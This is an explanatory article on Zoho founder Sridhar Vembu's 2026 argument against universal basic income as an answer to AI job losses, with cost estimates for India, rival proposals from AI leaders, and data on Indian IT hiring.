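# Sridhar Vembu's case against universal basic income as an answer to AI job losses

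## What Vembu said on 12 October 2026

Sridhar Vembu is the Indian founder and chief scientist of Zoho, a business software company. On 12 October 2026 he wrote on the social network X that AI now puts most intellectual jobs at risk, and that universal basic income is a bad answer. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. Its supporters see it as a way to protect people's livelihoods if machines take over much of their paid work. Vembu would rather people did the work they have always done, such as looking after children and the old, repairing soil and water, making music, and keeping up festivals and religious practice. He argues partly from economics and partly from his view of what makes a decent life, without clearly separating the two.

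### The post

Vembu began with mathematics, writing, "Pure mathematics, the highest intellectual activity known to man, is falling to AI." He called it a humbling moment. Rediff quoted the passage in *Sridhar Vembu Calls Universal Basic Income 'Dystopian'* (2026), an edited version of a report by the news agency Press Trust of India. A week earlier, *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), by Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT's mathematics department, had described AI solving long-open problems one after another.

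Vembu moved directly from mathematics to employment, writing that he "would assume" most intellectual jobs are at risk, including much of software. He reasoned that if machines can do what he ranks as the hardest thinking, they can presumably do the easier thinking most office workers are paid to do. He offered no separate evidence about those jobs.

Vembu then said that, living in a village, he does not worry about what humans will do, because people have "infinitely many things to do". He sorted these into nature, nurture, culture and scripture. Nature means restoring soil and water. Nurture covers raising children and caring for elders, and culture covers music, festivals, sport and entertainment. Scripture is the study and practice of spiritual traditions.

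Vembu contrasted this with basic income, which he called an "unimaginative and dystopian" vision and blamed on the intellect-worshipping modern man. He seems to mean that people who prize intellect above all else see nothing left for humans once machines think better, and so can imagine only a payment. Rediff also reports, in its own words, that he argued that a future built on basic income presupposes a monopoly over the means of production, which sovereign states can prevent, and that he rejected dependence on handouts.

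Vembu had criticised the idea before. In April 2026 he called "dystopian" the "universal high income" that Elon Musk wants governments to pay, Business Today's *AI impact* (2026) reported. In August he wrote of "the UBI hell", as quoted in Business Today's *Swiss teacher can buy an iPhone in days, Indian teacher needs months* (2026). But in February he had been much milder. Replying to critics of an earlier post, he said that if technology creates a surplus without creating jobs, how people get to consume that surplus becomes a matter of political economy. One path was his list of human pursuits and the other was basic income. Some societies would choose one, some the other, "and still others will combine the two", as quoted in ThePrint's *India’s CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* (2026). He was making a prediction, not endorsing basic income, but he did not then treat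 the two paths as incompatible.

### Vembu and Zoho

Vembu has lived since 2019 in Mathalamparai, a village in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, after returning from the United States. Forbes put the combined fortune of Vembu and his siblings at $6 billion in its 2025 list, according to ThePrint's *Sridhar Vembu says farmers, teachers, doctors, priests shouldn’t be ‘profit-driven’* (2026). He writes that much of software is at risk, and he works in software himself. He gave up the post of chief executive to become chief scientist, and he said in interviews collected by TelecomTalk (2025) that he spends about 70 per cent of his time in code and reviews it every day.

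Zoho is a private company that grew without outside investors. It sells more than 60 applications and has over a million paying customers and 150 million users, according to company figures in MEA Tech Watch's *Zoho Corporation achieves milestone of 150 million users*. In the financial year to March 2025, its revenue rose 17.8 per cent to ₹123.13 billion, but its net profit fell from ₹32.99 billion to ₹31.91 billion as it spent more on AI, cloud infrastructure and expansion abroad, according to company filings reported in Digital Terminal's *Zoho Hits Historic ₹12000 Crore Revenue Milestone in FY25*. Its profit margin fell from nearly 32 per cent to about 26 per cent.

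The day after the post on basic income, Vembu announced that Zoho's employees would not get their usual pay rise. Business Standard's *Zoho pauses annual pay hikes, cuts marketing spend amid rising AI costs* (2026) reports that the company had kept its headcount flat for 18 months and had cut its marketing budget. Vembu promised to try to prevent large-scale dismissals, though he called the general outlook for software jobs "grim". Free Press Journal reported that he had said in August that the Indian IT industry, including Zoho, had created few jobs in recent years, and that money that would once have paid for new staff was going to AI and data centres.

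Vembu writes about lost jobs as an employer who has stopped adding them. On 13 October he gave his reasons as a fourfold rise in server prices, fast-growing bills for AI usage, an uncertain market for software and a difficult geopolitical climate. These reasons explain why a company cannot afford to hire more people, but they do not show that AI is doing the work those people would have done, even though his 12 October post implied that AI was replacing people in intellectual jobs in general.

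Critics have also used Zoho's private ownership against Vembu. At the end of August he argued that farmers, teachers, doctors and priests should not be driven by profit, and that companies like his exist to support them. ThePrint's opinion article *Sridhar Vembu pursues profit. Why shouldn't farmers?* (2026) replied that Zoho's owners could have run the firm as a cooperative, paid out the surplus as wages or sold their products at cost, and that no fund manager would have stopped them. Vembu could answer that, in his scheme, the profit pays for the other vocations. But the objection shows how much that scheme depends on the goodwill of owners.

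### What a basic income is

A payment counts as a universal basic income if it has five features:

- It comes in cash, and not as food or vouchers.
- It is regular, every month for example, where a one-off grant would not qualify.
- It goes to each individual, not to the head of a household.
- It is universal, so the rich receive it too.
- It is unconditional, which means that nobody has to work, look for work or prove anything to get it.

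Rishihood University in India, which has published an essay on Vembu's views and the future of work, defines universal basic income as a regular, unconditional payment to all citizens.

The definition of a basic income does not specify an amount, so the payment may be a small sum on top of wages or enough to live on. Vembu objects to the larger kind, in a future where state payments have replaced earnings for most people. His objections apply much less to a modest payment to people who still have jobs.

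Means-tested welfare goes only to people whose income or wealth falls below a line. It costs less than a basic income because the state pays fewer people, but officials have to find out who qualifies, and they wrongly include some people and exclude others. The benefit also shrinks as the recipient earns more, so someone who takes a job loses part of it. Someone on a basic income keeps all of it after taking a job, though taxes may rise to pay for it.

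Under a job guarantee, the state promises paid work to anyone who asks for it, and must find work that is worth doing. India set up a limited version in 2005, the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promised rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year.

Indian supporters of basic income have built their case on the failings of such programmes. The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2016) summarised one argument against the employment scheme and the Public Distribution System, through which the government supplies staple foods. According to this argument, the food often ran short or failed to reach the poor, and the employment scheme produced poor-quality assets and gave unskilled workers less reason to train. The preferred alternative was an equal sum paid to every individual.

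Vembu's list of human work would suit a job guarantee, since a public employer could organise soil restoration and elder care. However, he does not ask for one in these posts.

### The argument in five premises

Vembu sets out his thinking in short posts, months apart, and leaves the reader to connect them. Put together, they amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI will take most intellectual jobs.
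2. People will need income payments only if a few owners monopolise production, and states can prevent that.
3. The work that remains for humans can be well paid.
4. There is enough of that work for everyone who needs it.
5. Living on handouts is worse than working.

The October 2026 post opens with a weaker form of the claim about intellectual jobs, that they are "at risk". Vembu had come to this view recently. In June 2025 he wrote of fully automating software, "We are nowhere close to that goal" (quoted in Business Today's *'If all software engineers are out of work'*, 2025). In October 2025 he was still telling interviewers that AI helps a really good programmer but doesn't replace one, and that it does best on boilerplate, the repetitive code that better programming languages would make unnecessary. He softened his position again on 29 October 2026, 17 days after the basic income post.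 He wrote that one person with AI may now do the computer work of ten, but that this does not leave 90 per cent of such workers with nothing, because industries that could never afford software engineers or digital marketers can now hire them. Prokerala's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* carries that post, in which he also expects a "painful rebalancing". The fairest version of his first premise is therefore that AI will remove a large share of today's intellectual jobs, with some new demand to offset the loss.

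Vembu had already made his point about monopoly by April 2024, in a post reproduced in *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*. He argued that if AI eliminated all jobs, it would have to be producing everything people need without human labour. Air costs nothing to produce, and nobody complains that it is free. Goods made without labour could be free in the same way, he argued, unless whoever owns the "magical AI" charges for them. Economists call such a charge economic rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. As a counter-example, he pointed to India's digital payments, which are practically free to users. In a June 2025 post he wanted governments to crack down on technology monopolies. In another, in April 2026, he told Musk that enforcing the existing anti-monopoly laws would be enough to bring prices down, and that copyright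 could be reconsidered if it was not.

Vembu said very little about pay in the October post. In Rediff's summary, the tasks he lists can provide purpose and income, but there is no explanation of where the income would come from. He had addressed that in August, when he argued that a region with "deep tech capability", his term for the ability to develop advanced technology and trade it on good terms, can choose to pay its teachers and farmers well.

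Vembu's most frequent and most confident claim is that there is plenty to do. In a June 2025 post, reported in Open Magazine's *Sridhar Vembu warns of AI’s impact on jobs, flags monopoly problem*, he denied that people would be left with nothing to do if software and factories ran themselves. In April 2026 he added that the work would stay human because people do not want robots to care for babies or the sick, or to serve as priests. But having endless things to do does not guarantee that there will be enough jobs. Most parents, for example, bring up their children without a wage. Someone living on a basic income could restore a pond or learn classical music just as well as someone paid to do it, and perhaps with more time. His examples count against basic income only if somebody will pay for the work, or if being paid for it matters in itself.

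Vembu's objection to handouts themselves is the least developed part of his case. The October evidence for it is Rediff's line about handouts. His February post on self-worth, which NDTV's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Says AI Cannot Replace Purpose-Driven Professions* also covered, comes closest to explaining it. There he warned that AI may pose a serious challenge to people whose self-worth rests on the economic value they add, and he recommended caring for others, music, and farming for the love of it. This is hard to reconcile with a dislike of handouts, because if a person's worth need not depend on economic value, it is unclear why a wage should confer dignity and a public payment take it away. His deeper worry may be about power. In August he wrote that regions without their own technology would end up in debt to those that supply it. A population living on transfers from the owners of AI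 would be in much the same position.

The conclusion can hold even if some of the premises fail. If competition made nearly everything as cheap as air, people would need little income from any source, and it would hardly matter whether priests and nurses earned good wages. If goods stayed expensive, people would have to live entirely on those wages, and there would have to be enough paid jobs for everyone. The objection to handouts depends on neither cheap goods nor good wages, so it would count against basic income even in a country that could easily afford one.

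Rediff's account of the October post includes no programme, wage or tax, and doesn't specify who would employ the person caring for an elderly neighbour, or at what rate. The post also doesn't rely on the usual hopeful reply to automation, that new technology creates unforeseen occupations. Farmers, musicians, priests and people who look after the sick have existed for as long as villages have. India already employs millions of them, so their current pay is a test of the claim that such work can support people decently.

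## The income proposals he rejects, and what one would cost India

AI company leaders and investors have proposed several ways to support people who lose their work to AI, only some of which are strictly basic incomes. Vembu was criticizing Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, when he used the word "dystopian". Related ideas have come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Vinod Khosla, an Indian-born investor who backed OpenAI early. India's government estimated the cost of a basic income in 2017, for reasons unrelated to AI.

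### Cash from the government

On 17 April 2026 Musk wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He did not specify an amount, a tax to fund it or a starting date. He said there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods much faster than the money supply grew. His mention of the money supply suggests that he expects the government to create at least some of the money, since taxes would only move existing money around. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, describes the payment as unconditional and notes that Musk has said little else about it.

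Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher who has long argued for basic income, allows in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that the prediction about inflation could come true, but he calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". Vembu also attacked the prediction, but on the grounds that real abundance would make prices fall.

Musk has also said that money will stop mattering by 2036, according to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If that happened, nobody would need a cheque, so his proposal makes most sense for the years before, when people would have lost their wages but still have to pay for rent and food. Goods would not yet be abundant in those years, so his argument about inflation is weakest when people would need the money most.

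In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that if AI causes large job losses and permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments will probably have to support a significant fraction of the labour force for the long term. A basic income is one way to do this. He would fund it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, the profit from selling shares and other assets. He does not define the relevant companies. A tax on AI developers alone would probably raise much less than one on every firm that replaces staff with AI.

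Until then Amodei prefers measures that keep people in work. Wage insurance would compensate people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and tax incentives would reward employers for avoiding layoffs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on 10 June, listed basic income among his proposals only as a possibility.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as Amodei's essay, links each response to a level of American unemployment. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic proposes training grants, wage insurance and wider access to capital accounts, which give people their own investments before they need help. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It considers basic income only at "unprecedented" unemployment, alongside state investment funds and other ways of sharing ownership. The page doesn't define "unprecedented"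 with a figure, but American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933, so the word would mean a higher rate than that if taken literally.

Anthropic adds that governments should watch wages, underemployment and the labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work. In India those would matter more than the unemployment rate, which could stay low while incomes collapsed. Few Indians can afford to stay out of work for long, and someone who loses an office job may go back to the family farm or drive a taxi.

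### Shares, computing power and services

Altman first backed cash, helping to fund an American trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better, TechSpot reported. Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning the processing power that runs the AI model, and could use it, sell it, or give it to cancer researchers. Many would presumably sell, which would give them a cash income that rose and fell with the price of computing.

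By spring 2026 he was telling The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to a Basic Income Earth Network news item, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). He now favoured computing power or a public wealth fund, which would give citizens a stake in what AI earns. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because he had already proposed a national fund of company shares in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*.

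Altman's company, OpenAI, took up the idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the plan, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open where the first money would come from. Gardels points to a separate idea of Altman's, under which every company above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of its market value each year. After ten years, a fund that kept all those shares would own a little over a fifth of each large company.

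OpenAI has also spent more than a year discussing a much smaller proposal with White House officials. It would donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants other AI companies to give up similar stakes. For every trillion dollars that a company is worth, a 5 per cent stake would put $50 billion in the fund, or about $150 for each American. At a return of 4 per cent, that would pay each person $6 a year. But the fund could pay out before any mass unemployment, and it would grow if AI companies became far more valuable.

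Khosla has supported cash, services and shared ownership at different times. In August 2025 he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that AI could give every Indian a personal tutor, lawyer and doctor for under a dollar a month (Entrepreneur India, *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision*, 2025). He wanted the Indian government to make AI services common infrastructure, as it had done with digital payments. Vembu had used digital payments as his example of a technology people can use practically free.

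Two months later Khosla suggested that the American government take 10 per cent of every public company and put it in "a national pool for the people", The American Bazaar (2025) reported. He also wants to tax capital gains as ordinary income, according to Fortune (2026).

Khosla argues that governments could afford a basic income because falling prices would leave people needing little money. In 2025 he expected that by 2050, $10,000 would buy what $50,000 bought in 2025. By March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he had brought the date forward to 2040 and was saying that $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today, including housing, food and health care. He gives no trigger like Anthropic's unemployment levels, but he thinks some redistribution will be essential by 2050 and that each country will choose its own form.

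### Where "dystopian" fits

According to Business Today's (2026) summary, Vembu objected in April that Musk assumes technology will displace all paid work, so governments will have to pay people to consume what automated factories produce. This describes Musk's proposal well, since Musk expects work to become optional, and in his plan people contribute nothing to production except demand.

It describes Amodei much less well. Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and ranks the need for meaning and purpose above the need for money. He leaves meaning out of his policy proposals because he thinks society as a whole has to work it out. Vembu's charge in October, that supporters of basic income can imagine nothing better for humans, is therefore unfair to him. Vembu would have a stronger case if he said that much of the labour force might still end up living on whatever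 the government decided to pay.

The objection to handouts mostly doesn't apply to shares. Shareholders have a right to the income from what they own, so they don't depend on a giver who can stop giving. Most of Vembu's own wealth is a stake in Zoho, and he still writes code every day.

How much a public fund shares this advantage depends on who owns the shares. If citizens hold them in personal accounts, a government would have to confiscate property to take them away. If the state holds the shares and pays out the returns, politicians can change the payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed state fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit.

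Khosla is the most awkward case for Vembu because the two men agree on so much. In his Financial Times article *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, Khosla expects people to value the human touch and strive to master a skill, which is close to Vembu's picture of village life. But he also describes most of today's jobs as "servitude to survival", and he would let AI do much of the teaching and medical work that Vembu wants people to keep doing.

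They use the word "dystopia" for opposite outcomes. Khosla Ventures' website describes an economic dystopia in which wealth concentrates at the top while work loses its value, and presents a basic income as one of the remedies.

### India's debate

In January 2017 the Economic Survey, the Indian finance ministry's yearly report on the economy, devoted a chapter to basic income. It was written under Arvind Subramanian, then the chief economic adviser, who wanted to know whether cash could do better than some 950 central government welfare schemes. Those schemes lost money before it reached recipients and often missed the poorest districts.

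Subramanian's team settled on ₹7,620 a year for each person, or ₹635 a month. This was well below the poverty line, but they calculated that it would lift almost everyone above it, because even very poor people already earn or grow something and the payment only had to make up the difference. They assumed the richest quarter of the population would be left out, which brought the cost to 4.9 per cent of GDP, about as much as the existing central schemes. Subramanian thought the idea was ready for serious discussion, though not necessarily for use.

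The scheme was designed to address poverty. Its payment would close a small gap in income but could not replace a salary, so it would do much less for someone who had lost all their earnings to AI.

In 2019 the Congress party, then in opposition, promised ₹72,000 a year to the poorest fifth of families and lost the election. *From NYAY to AI* (Khar, 2026) describes how the governing alliance opposed the plan and then introduced its own cash payments, especially for women, in one state after another. Opposition parties did the same in the states they ran.

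Tamil Nadu, where Vembu lives, pays ₹1,000 a month to more than 13 million women who head households and meet limits on income and assets. Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra, Bihar, West Bengal and Punjab have similar schemes. None of these is a basic income, because men and better-off women get nothing, but they show that Indian states can deliver cash every month on a large scale. When Tamil Nadu launched its scheme in 2023, the state government presented the money as recognition of women's unpaid work at home. The scheme comes close to paying for what Vembu calls nurture, though the amount is far below a wage.

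The government's economic advisers have been wary of both AI layoffs and cash transfers. In the Economic Survey of January 2025, V. Anantha Nageswaran, the chief economic adviser, warned companies that if they introduced AI without sensitivity to workers, the state might have to tax the profits from replacing labour, which he thought would leave everyone worse off. A year later, his Survey estimated that the states' unconditional cash transfers, most of them to women, came to about ₹1.7 trillion a year. Around half the states paying them were expected to run revenue deficits, which means borrowing to cover day-to-day spending.

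Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser at the finance ministry, replied to Musk in April 2026 that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. He also disagreed with Musk about job losses, as he expected AI to create new jobs in the medium term (Business Today, 2026).

### What ₹1,000 a month would cost

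Suppose India paid ₹1,000 a month to each of its roughly 1.45 billion people:

1.45 billion × ₹1,000 × 12 = ₹17.4 trillion a year

The payment would cost about ten times what the states spend on their cash transfers. The central budget for 2026-27 was based on a GDP of about ₹393 trillion and central revenue, excluding borrowing, of about ₹35 trillion. The payment would therefore take 4.4 per cent of GDP but about half of the central government's revenue. The main problem is that India collects little central tax for the size of its economy.

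| Monthly payment per person | Who gets it | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Compared with central revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹1,000 | Three quarters of the population | ₹13 trillion | 3.3% | Over a third |
| ₹1,000 | Everyone | ₹17.4 trillion | 4.4% | About half |
| ₹2,000 | Everyone | ₹34.8 trillion | 8.9% | Nearly all of it |
| ₹30,000 | Everyone | ₹522 trillion | 133% | About 15 times as much |

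After a decade of inflation, ₹1,000 a month is worth roughly what Subramanian's ₹635 was in 2017. Paying it to the same three quarters of the population would now cost 3.3 per cent of GDP instead of 4.9 per cent, because the economy has grown faster than prices and population. Business Today's April explainer put the cost of paying ₹7,500 a year, or ₹625 a month, at ₹10.5 trillion. That payment is far too small to count as a high income.

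Nobody could live decently on ₹1,000 a month. India last set an official poverty line for 2011-12, and economists at the State Bank of India have updated it to ₹1,632 a month per person in the countryside and ₹1,944 in towns, at 2023-24 prices. The payment would cover about 60 per cent of the rural line and half of the urban one. It would still help a poor family of five, who would get ₹5,000 a month on top of what they earn. But a payment of ₹2,000, close to the poverty line today, would take almost all central revenue.

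The last row of the table is closer to what Musk has in mind. Large Indian IT companies have long paid new graduates around ₹350,000 a year, or just under ₹30,000 a month. If India divided everything it produces equally among its people, each would get about ₹22,600 a month. No tax could therefore pay everyone a graduate engineer's starting salary, and Sanyal is plainly right about the present economy. Musk would answer that AI will multiply output first, but then India could not start paying until it had.

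A payment of ₹1,000 is feasible, but the government would have to raise the money. It could recover some of the payments by taxing the rich, but only a small minority of Indians pay income tax. Food and fertiliser subsidies cost the central government about ₹4 trillion a year, so abolishing both would cover less than a quarter of the cost. Khar expects intense resistance to any such cut, and poor families would have to spend part of the new cash on grain they now get free.

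Khosla's national pool would not bring in much either. Indian listed companies were worth roughly ₹450 trillion in 2025. A 10 per cent stake in them, earning 4 per cent a year, would pay each Indian about ₹100 a month. His AI services, such as legal advice, would cost about a tenth as much as the ₹1,000 payment, at a dollar a month per person, but people would still need money for food.

It also matters which country gets to tax AI profits. Altman's fund would pay American citizens, and most of the companies Amodei's tax might cover are American too. India could tax their sales to Indian customers. It introduced a levy on foreign digital companies in 2016 but abolished the last part of it in April 2025, while seeking a trade deal with the United States.

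## Are most intellectual jobs at risk?

Vembu had good reason to write that pure mathematics was falling to AI. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that smooth fluid motion in the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI credits an internal AI system with the proof and says the question had been open for roughly 90 years. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

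On 6 October, six days before Vembu's post, OpenAI released 372 more results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history and listed his favourite results in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards that proof for as long as he had known her.

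On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different. Theorists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP question. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares the two proofs.

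### From proofs to office work

Vembu's inference from mathematics to jobs is doubtful, because the tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for machines. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for fifty years, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neither could answer a customer's complaint.

Mathematics also suits AI better than most office work does, because a computer can check the answer. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that "the computer is extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). An AI company can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep only the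 proofs that pass. It also knows in advance what the model has to prove, since Riemann wrote down his hypothesis in 1859. A manager who asks for a marketing plan usually can't define a good one beforehand, and may need months to find out whether it worked.

Even a correct proof may be of little use to the people who receive it. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. A consultant who delivered a report in that state would have to rewrite it. Aaronson wrote three days after the release that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects some once mathematicians understand the ideas.

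Software is harder to check than a theorem but easier than a marketing plan. Programmers can test much of it automatically, but only against a description of what it should do, and customers often get that description wrong. The South First's *Vembu’s ‘alternative livelihoods’ warning jolts coders* (2026), an opinion article by Raghu Ram Mahamkali, the founder of an AI company, makes this the main objection to Vembu. Mahamkali argues that AI has made code easy to produce, while proving it correct has become easier much more slowly. Somebody still has to work out what the client needs, connect the new program to old systems and take responsibility when it fails.

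This objection has lost some of its force. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean 45 times as much useful work, and Anthropic's engineers know its tools better than almost anyone. But the company evidently trusts code that its engineers did not write. Those engineers increasingly direct the model and review its work, so the difficulty of checking code protects reviewers' jobs more than programmers' jobs. One reviewer may be able to check as much code as several programmers used to write.

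The mathematician Po-Shen Loh starts from the same breakthroughs but reaches the opposite conclusion from Vembu. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argues that humans must stay in charge of AI in every field, because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. He expects this to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. Loh makes a strong case that people should do this work, but his prediction depends on employers being willing to pay for it. A company that can save money by leaving out human supervisors may well do so unless the law forbids it. Vembu's claim that there are "infinitely many things to do" has the same weakness, because someone must be willing to pay for those things too.

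### What Vembu said before and after

Vembu had reached much the same view of software eight months earlier. On 6 February 2026 he advised people who write code for a living, including himself, to "start considering alternative livelihoods". NDTV's *'Start Considering Alternative Livelihoods'* describes the two examples he gave. Someone who knew no programming had used AI to make an app of the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture, and Anthropic had used Claude to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions a machine can run. In the same post he shared a long conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini about who would own such technology.

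The compiler is impressive engineering, but unusually easy to check. C has a published standard, and engineers can run a new compiler on existing programs and compare the output with that of older compilers. Most business software has no comparable standard or older implementations to test against.

Indian programmers disagreed about the advice. The South First reports that Akshay Saini, who teaches software development, called it bold but premature because AI does not take responsibility for what it builds. The writer Arnab Ray pointed out that programmers had survived earlier automation, including compilers, by moving on to higher-level work. Arvind Swamy, an actor and entrepreneur, thought engineering would survive but not the Indian industry's business model, which depends on supplying large numbers of engineers for less than they would cost in the client's country. Swamy's prediction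 is the most worrying for India, since the work could continue with far fewer people.

On 2 August Vembu blamed spending on AI and data centres for the lack of new IT jobs. He said the industry had avoided large layoffs, and he pointed to the steep rise in server and memory prices. Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why AI Is Not Creating New IT Jobs* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether an already saturated market needed more software. He expected political pressure for basic income to grow and saw elements of it in India already.

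Hiring should recover when server prices fall if expensive servers are the main reason for the lack of jobs, but if AI is doing the work, cheaper servers will make the lack of jobs worse. The large IT services companies have coped with the costs better than Zoho. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS, the biggest of them, kept its operating margin at 24 per cent in the quarter to September, and Infosys kept its at 21 per cent, partly through AI-led productivity gains. Zoho is more exposed to hardware prices because it runs its products on its own servers, whereas these companies mainly sell their employees' time.

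On 29 October, Vembu wrote that one person with AI might do the work of ten. By then he had extended his warning to "any job performed on the computer". The news agency IANS reported that he advised people to accept the change and prepare for it. He was nonetheless more hopeful than in August, because he now expected cheaper services to attract new customers. But if the market for software is already saturated, lower prices will not attract many new customers.

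### When one person does the work of ten

Some simple arithmetic shows how many new customers Vembu needs:

jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much, 100 workers become:

| Demand for the service | Jobs left | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 90 |
| Doubles | 20 | 80 |
| Rises fivefold | 50 | 50 |
| Rises tenfold | 100 | 0 |

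Vembu is right that 90 per cent of workers need not lose their jobs. But four in five would still lose them if demand doubled, and half would if it rose fivefold. To save every job, demand would have to rise tenfold, which means growing by about 26 per cent a year over ten years or 58 per cent a year over five.

Job losses also depend on prices. If the price of the service falls to a tenth, in line with the labour it needs, customers who keep their spending the same will buy ten times as much, and all the jobs will survive. But AI costs money, as Vembu knows from Zoho's accounts. If it costs as much as the remaining wages, the price can fall only to a fifth, and customers would have to double their total spending to keep everyone employed.

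Demand has sometimes grown enough to outweigh the labour that machines save. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, but the number of weavers rose because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Demand for software could grow in the same way, since many small Indian businesses have never commissioned any.

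However, a new customer may not need to hire anyone. The person who made the Bhagavad Gita app is the kind of customer Vembu has in mind, someone with an idea for a program but no programming skills, and built it without an engineer. A shopkeeper who can ask an AI model for a website will add to the demand for websites without creating work for a web designer. If customers do part of the new work themselves, the table overstates the number of jobs left.

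### Hiring at the large Indian IT companies

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That does not look like an industry in which one worker has replaced ten. However, the comparison overstates the improvement, because TCS's decision in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people held down the earlier figure.

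HCLTech announced its largest quarterly increase in headcount in four years the day Vembu wrote his post about basic income (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026). The TCS figures below come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), and the Infosys figures come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and Business Standard.

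| Company | Employees on 30 September 2026 | Change, April to June | Change, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +9,279 | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 332,542 | Almost none | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | −3,292 | +6,450 |

Over a full year the growth is much smaller. Infosys had 551 more employees than in September 2025, and HCLTech about 3,700 more. Wipro, another of the five, cut its workforce in the latest quarter. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that at this rate the five companies would add fewer people over the year than in any year of the past decade.

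Sales are also growing slowly. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue rose by 2.3 per cent at HCLTech, 1.2 per cent at Infosys and 0.5 per cent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Vasu describes the link between revenue and staff as "largely still linear". If AI had made each employee ten times as productive and prices had stayed the same, revenue would have grown much faster than staff numbers. Falling prices could hide some of the gain, since a company that does more work for each client at a lower price can report flat revenue. But hiding a tenfold gain would take price cuts of 90 per cent, which clients would probably have noticed.

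Job losses vary with experience and type of work, which averages do not show. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, said that companies were laying off more people with five to twelve years' experience than they were replacing. The losses were in maintaining applications, testing software by hand and providing basic technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16 per cent a year, while IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3 per cent. People who lose their jobs often lack the skills for these growing fields.

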